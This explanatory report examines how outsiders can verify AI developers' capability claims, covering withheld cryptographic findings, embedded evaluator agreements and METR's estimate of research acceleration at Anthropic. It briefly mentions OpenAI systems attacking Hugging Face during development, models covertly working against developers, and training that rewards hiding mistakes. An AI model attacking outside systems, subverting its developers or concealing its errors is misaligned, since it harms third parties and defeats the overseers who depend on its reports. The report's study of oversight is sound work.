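In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public could not check the findings when they were announced. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

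The reason for secrecy is very strong: banks, governments and websites need time to replace vulnerable systems, and a published method could help attackers in the meantime. Attackers would know where to look even if they learned only the name of an algorithm.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided some confirmation two days before the companies' statement, just after the NSA had warned of discoveries by AI companies that affected cryptography in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists there was a new and valid discovery concerning algorithms currently in use. He said it was separate from a theoretical attack on newer standards that Anthropic had published that week. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News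 International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive.

This is much better evidence than the companies' word alone. The NCSC has cryptographic expertise and no AI model to sell, and it would embarrass itself by vouching for an empty discovery. But Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and he said questions about who made the discovery should go to the NSA. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, so the two governments' assessments may not be fully independent. He also spoke of one discovery, while the companies each describe separate findings.

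The public therefore has decent grounds to believe that someone found a real weakness, but has to trust the companies about what the models contributed. The companies credit "researchers" who were "testing unreleased models", which could mean anything from a model that found the attack alone to one that helped an expert with a calculation. Outsiders also can't tell how severe the weaknesses are or whether the two companies worked independently.

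Each company could let outsiders check its account later by publishing a commitment, the short fingerprint described in the previous section, to a file that it keeps secret for now. The file would contain the attack, the name of the model snapshot, and the full log of what the model and the researchers did. Once most systems had moved to the new standards, the company would release the file, and anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint and test the attack. The joint statement includes no such commitment. Publishing one wouldn't help attackers, as long as the company mixed in secret random numbers, so the security argument for withholding the methods doesn't apply to the commitment.

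A commitment would prove that the company had exactly this file on the day it published the fingerprint. A company can fake a forecast by committing to every possible outcome and later revealing only the right one, but it can't fake an attack this way, because the revealed file has to contain one that works. The log is easier to fake, since a company could edit it before making the commitment. A fingerprint published now couldn't prove when the discovery happened or that the companies had worked independently. For that, each company would have had to publish its own fingerprint before they discussed their findings.

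If the attack is fast enough to run, the companies could prove their claim sooner by breaking a new key created by an outside cryptographer. They would not have to reveal their method, but the test would show which algorithm was weak, so they would have to do it in private or wait.

### Which abilities leave something to check

All these results were hard to find but comparatively easy to check. The table shows how far that holds for other kinds of claim.

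| Claim about a model | What the developer could publish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It proved a theorem | A formal statement and proof | Whether the result is new, and how much people helped |
| It broke a code | The recovered key or a forged signature | How much people helped |
| It forecasts well | Dated forecasts for every question | Whether someone adjusted them by hand |
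| It writes good software | The code and its tests | Whether the people who maintain the software would accept it |
| It could help a novice make a weapon | Little that is safe to release | Nearly everything, for the public |
| It makes researchers faster | Totals and survey answers | How long the work would have taken without it |
| It cannot or will not do something dangerous | Records of failed attempts | Whether a better attempt would succeed |

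Even for the claims at the top of the table, a product shows only that the model succeeded once, with whatever help it had. Suppose Model M proves 20 open conjectures. The proofs are equally valid whether M tried 25 problems or 10,000, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for M would want to know how many it tried. The developer would have to publish the failures too, and the public could not tell whether the list was complete unless the developer had named the problems in advance.

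Most of the evidence for the last three claims is in records that the company has reasons to keep private. An outsider can check those claims only if the company lets them see the records.

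## Outside evaluators who see unpublished evidence

A developer that won't publish its records can still show them to an outside evaluator, who tells the public which claims the records support. Similarly, a financial auditor examines a sample of invoices that shareholders never see and signs an opinion on the company's accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs this kind of auditing because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

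When an outside evaluator reviews unpublished evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. They need to know what the developer let the evaluator see, and whether the developer could change the report.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Evaluators differ in how much of the model they can reach, how much the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat these separately, which is useful because a company can be generous with one and stingy with another. For Model M, the main kinds of access would work like this:

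| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it could reveal about M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The product that customers use, after release | Whether the system on sale scores 80% on benchmark B |
| Black-box access before release | M's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or with the filters off | Whether M failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused |
| Grey-box access | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token | More precise scores from the same number of runs |
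| White-box access | All internal values, and the ability to train M further | Abilities that M doesn't show in ordinary tests |
| Company records | Training data, earlier test results and details of safeguards | Whether M had seen B's answers, and how many variants the developer tried |
| Staff interviews | Explanations from the people who did the work | Tests that staff abandoned, and problems that nobody wrote down |

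Company records and interviews can expose problems that more testing would miss. If the developer tried ten variants of M and announced the best one, an evaluator could not learn about the other nine by testing that one. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argues for interviewing employees because they "tell you what you're missing".

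Evaluators also need time to design tests, fix the ones that break and run them again. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is at the short end of the range of access periods that Charnock and colleagues describe, which extends to more than 20 working days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access to the model. Black-box access and a little information might be enough for a minor update. A model much more capable than the last one would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They would reserve white-box access for the largest jumps in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result.

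Deeper access creates risks for the company. Someone with token probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and someone who can study the filters may learn how to get past them. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly control these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. These methods take up staff time, and many companies have little experience with them.

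The timing of outside evaluation also matters. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before it came out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before release, and that the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. No test of the final version could have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

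### How much the auditor takes on trust

An evaluator with white-box access to a model may still be relying on the company's word that it is the right model. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence each audit justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says; the findings mainly concern one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for the most capable AI |
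| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says; the auditor sees more unpublished material and looks at the company as a whole | The proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Less again, but the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little; the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In an AAL-1 audit of Model M, the auditor might rerun benchmark B and read the test logs, but would have to assume that the developer had handed over all of them. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the staff who ran the test and search the company's computing records for undisclosed runs. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to be able to detect forgery in those records. Cryptographic and hardware proofs of which model ran could help with that, although they can't show that a company has disclosed every test.

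An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A finding about M's 1 March snapshot would lapse for customers once the developer replaced that snapshot.

### How METR reported on confidential material

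By mid-2026 METR had tried several ways of telling the public about documents that the public couldn't read. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, and the review discusses the redactions as well as the argument. Readers of the redacted version therefore have an outside evaluator's opinion of what was removed.

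In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about the danger of a model automating AI research. It published its original review, an updated one, and an appendix explaining the differences. The update accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report, and METR promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. Publishing both versions is useful because readers can see whether the reviewer's opinion softened during discussions with the company and look for the reason.

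METR gave companies more control in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies at once. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential information it could disclose. The right to approve disclosures probably helped persuade the companies to take part, but it also let them withhold facts that readers would need to judge METR's conclusions.

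All of these reviews depend on companies answering questions honestly, because METR could not check every reply. A company that tried to deceive its reviewers might well succeed.

### Pledges and conditions in September 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access close to that of an employee. Industry leaders backed the idea in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Amodei also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

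On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, many of them evaluators themselves, set out what such pledges should mean in practice. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) carries the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
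- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
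- Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The same week, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, working through its AI arm, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work, although Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Payment alone would not break the letter's conditions, which bar it only if it depends on the findings. The ban on other significant business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it also advises businesses on which AI products to adopt.

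OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One of them gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies have long asked the same of people who find security holes, and for a similar reason: a published flaw can help attackers until someone repairs it. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that a developer exaggerated its model's abilities, because attackers gain nothing from learning that.

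On 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the press called the White House Accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. The plan also covers board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

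The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break a promise but not a law. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another's exaggerations, but they can't see one another's internal records, and a company that exposed a rival would have to expect the same in return.

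### The dispute over who decides what to publish

Citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reportedly feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to ban evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

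Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators that have already worked with it choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Until a new firm has become familiar with its models, Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve that firm's reports. OpenAI said it was not asking for sign-off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to take out confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

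The two replies describe very different powers. A company that can remove details can weaken the evidence for a finding, but readers will still see the finding and learn that something is missing, whereas a company that must approve the report can stop it from appearing. Anthropic has a fair point that a newcomer may misunderstand what it sees, but Anthropic could correct factual errors before publication or publish a reply. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies this chance to correct errors while protecting the conclusions from undue influence.

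Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what a company regards as a trade secret can overlap with evidence about risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. The finding matters to the public, but a full explanation might teach competitors how the method works. The evaluator could describe the effect and how often it occurred, and leave out the details of the method. Some disputes about what to publish will remain, and someone other than the company ought to settle them.

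Practice at Anthropic already varies. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI has sped up the company's research. The next section covers that assessment in detail.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations will do quite different jobs.

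Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of this and the other agreements at length. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.

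Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not designed to verify anything for the public.

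Apollo and Transluce have been open about their terms, so readers can compare those terms with the evaluators' letter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the details of its terms.

| Term | Evaluators' letter | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior employees doing comparable work | Selected models, training versions, data and monitoring systems, plus approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
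| What the company may redact | Only material in five sensitive categories, and only for a limited time | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Disclosing the limits | Evaluators publish their terms and the nature of their access | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can report refused requests, and say if restrictions affected its conclusions |
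| What evaluators can't publish | Nothing beyond the redactions | Information from staff conversations, unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently | Any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI may redact far more of Transluce's report than the letter would allow. It can remove "non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, so the redactions could cover most of the evidence. Transluce has editorial control over the rest and will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. These arrangements come close to the direct contact with a board requested in the letter.

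The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. Companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, so the ban would keep the public from seeing results about the systems that may matter most. Transluce will be able to compare its results on released and internal models, but readers will see only the results on released models.

OpenAI has an understandable reason to restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations. An engineer may misremember something or repeat a rumour, which a report should not present as established fact. But OpenAI can also refuse to confirm a true remark. Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to confirm what is true.

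Critics told NPR that the arrangements were much narrower than Altman's promise. Von Arx said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none had access to Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage employees from raising complaints about management.

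OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees on that last point, writing that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

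### When access does not produce evidence

An evaluator's presence inside a company is not evidence that the company's claims are true. A developer could advertise that independent experts spent four months in its offices even if the experts had been unable to reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the limits on Apollo's access might have this result.

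An evaluator who reads a random sample of transcripts can expose fairly rare misbehaviour. If the company picks the transcripts, finding nothing wrong proves very little. An evaluator who can't choose the transcripts should at least say how the company chose them.

Apollo will assess the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use. In the first stage of the project, OpenAI is providing its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, which would not include any attempts the systems missed. METR's access seems better suited to finding missed attempts, because it includes records of the model's behaviour throughout the chosen training run, and METR decides what to search for.

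A good report would let a reader trace each conclusion to what the evaluators saw. For Model M, the evaluators might report that they obtained logs of every run on benchmark B, matched them against the company's computing records, and found three tested variants that the announcement left out. If the company redacted the variants' scores, the evaluators could still report whether M's score was the highest. A statement that "the evaluators had extensive access and identified no major concerns" would be much less useful, even if the access was the same.

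Someone also has to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. METR's work in May is somewhat encouraging because METR expected Anthropic to revise its report. But revising a document is much easier than delaying a product, and a company can accept small corrections while ignoring a more demanding recommendation. Even Transluce's unredacted report to the board committee doesn't oblige OpenAI to change anything.

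Companies could make their responses easier to follow by publishing a list of evaluators' recommendations, with a date and a reason for accepting or rejecting each one. They could keep sensitive recommendations in a confidential version for the board and let the evaluators check the public totals. After a few assessments, outsiders could see whether the companies ever accept advice that costs them money.

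### Why payment is only part of independence

People often worry that evaluators won't criticise a company that pays them. Transluce avoids this by accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. But Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access, so it has a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more material, and has yet to finalise the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027.

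Other sources of funding also create problems. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. A critic might suspect them of exaggerating dangers, just as others suspect paid evaluators of playing them down. The best protection against both suspicions is to publish enough of the method for people who disagree to check it.

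Government evaluators don't need money from AI companies, but they answer to politicians. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety, is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Although this doesn't show that anyone altered a finding, it means government funding would need its own protections.

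People who move between evaluators and AI companies also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI next year may go easy on it, and one who used to work there may be reluctant to criticize old colleagues. Companies also worry that an evaluator will leave for a competitor. OpenAI's rules for the November projects include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which people may not switch sides.

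A ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once would protect trade secrets but make evaluators less independent, because an organisation with one client has more to lose by offending it. Few groups can do this work, and METR's study of several companies shows the public benefit of having the same people compare them. Using separate teams within one organisation, with rules against sharing files, would do less harm than a ban.

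### Remedies from financial auditing

Accountants have long faced similar conflicts. In 2000, the firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. In 2002, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how public companies deal with their auditors. Most of the remedies people now propose for AI have a counterpart in that law.

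| Problem | Proposal for AI | Rule for US public companies |
|---|---|---|
| A company looks for a lenient evaluator | Standard terms that prevent such shopping (Brundage and colleagues) | Independent directors, instead of managers, appoint and oversee the auditor |
| The evaluator sells the company other services | No other significant business between them (AI Evaluator Forum) | Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit |
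| Staff move between the two sides | Cooling-off periods in both directions (Brundage and colleagues) | An auditor who takes a top finance job at a client generally disqualifies the old firm for a year |
| Nobody checks the evaluators | A non-profit body that holds auditors to account and can revoke their accreditation (Brundage and colleagues) | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can penalise them |

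Brundage and colleagues want the new body to stay outside government so that it can keep up with the industry, but they want the government to approve its standards. Similarly, the Accounting Oversight Board is a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The precedent is less helpful on who should pay evaluators, because public companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. In a pooled scheme like the one Anthropic says it would prefer, all the large developers might pay into a fund, and an independent board would assign evaluators to companies. No developer could then punish a critical report by withholding the next fee, although it could still hand over documents slowly.

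Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model tends to deceive people. Two honest teams could therefore examine the same records and disagree. Embedding several organisations, as the letter recommends, would at least reveal such disagreements.

The biggest difference between financial audits and AI evaluations is that public companies must be audited. A company that dismisses a critical auditor has to hire another and disclose the change, but an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can let the agreement expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could make audits a condition of buying AI systems, especially for health and defence, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep inviting evaluators even after a critical report.

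## One claim followed through: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In February and August 2026, Anthropic published statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reviewed both statements and spent eleven weeks examining the company's records to make its own estimate. Few capability claims get such a thorough outside check, but the public still can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative.

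A company whose models help to build better models might make progress faster than anyone can assess the results. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules, therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

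### The February report and its staff survey

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Anthropic's models.

METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. One reason was the survey's small sample. If none of 20 people thinks a model could replace a researcher, the share among all staff could still plausibly be as high as 14%. METR also wanted more detailed answer options, since a survey with only a few options can't distinguish a small speed-up from a large one. It objected to the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers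 to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, a mistake that matters more when few people respond.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research long before automating all of it. A model might help all researchers work faster even if it couldn't replace any of them.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed.

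Anthropic had also relied heavily on evidence that readers couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR saw some of this material through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Unlike redactions, omissions of this kind aren't marked for readers.

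### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in mid-August and covered events up to 15 July. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration.

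Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", matched its best guess, but it would have fitted an estimate of 1.3 equally well. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold is two. Anthropic could have published its central estimate and its doubts without revealing how it trains its models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after that date. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when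 the report came out.

By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thought Anthropic had already met it.

### What METR did at Anthropic

METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the methods and figures. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

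METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic's records.

METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict of interest to review the person's work.

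### How the capability index gives 1.9

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them.

METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, so the older one would be about 15. Anthropic would then have made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

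The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't account for METR's choices about how to analyse the data. Under other choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. METR judges overall, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

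When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

The case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an Anthropic system card to about 1.9. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company did not plan to release one internal model, called Model 2.

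Even the published chart can be interpreted in more than one way. dprkay replotted it and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% refers only to the increase in speed. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

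The public has little evidence for this part of METR's conclusion because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. METR did report that it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, which outsiders had been unable to establish. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier post about Mythos Preview, considered whether Anthropic had simply used more computation but found no reliable figures for recent models.

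The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, around the time that companies introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models had no such acceleration until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year or so later.

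METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration then. The disagreement is about why Anthropic's progress is still fast. Its continued speed doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. The best evidence is presumably in the material that Anthropic redacted.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

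### What Anthropic redacted and how METR told readers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

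METR's terms let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see which bottlenecks METR examined in detail.

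METR's redaction statements are informative partly because they differ between assessments. In its study of several companies earlier in the year, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but had made no redactions and not changed their conclusions. A reader can tell that the November assessment requires much more trust than either of these.

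Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor could save time and money if it knew which of Anthropic's methods had worked best or what was slowing the company down. But the redactions also prevent other experts, who might reach a different conclusion, from interpreting the evidence for the public. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to put it together.

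Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and it reported this too. It acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be lenient, though here it criticised Anthropic openly.

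### Why code, staff impressions and progress give different numbers

Some of Anthropic's other published measures of its AI use suggest a much larger effect. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. It warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity instead of quality.

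Thomas Kwa of METR estimates from the increase in code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line is as good as before and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If staff had spent no time on that 26%, and AI had not helped with the rest, they would have finished everything only about 1.35 times as fast.

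People's estimates of AI's effect depend on what they are asked. In METR's AI usage survey (2026), respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts instead of three has worked faster, but the extra charts may be worth little. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff have informally reported that internal models speed them up much more, by about 12 times.

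Cotra uses a simple economic model to show how a speed-up that large could be consistent with only a doubling of progress:

1. Models improve because developers use more computation and because they find better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to provide all the extra progress. Suppose methods used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress. To double the total, methods then have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
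2. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labour.
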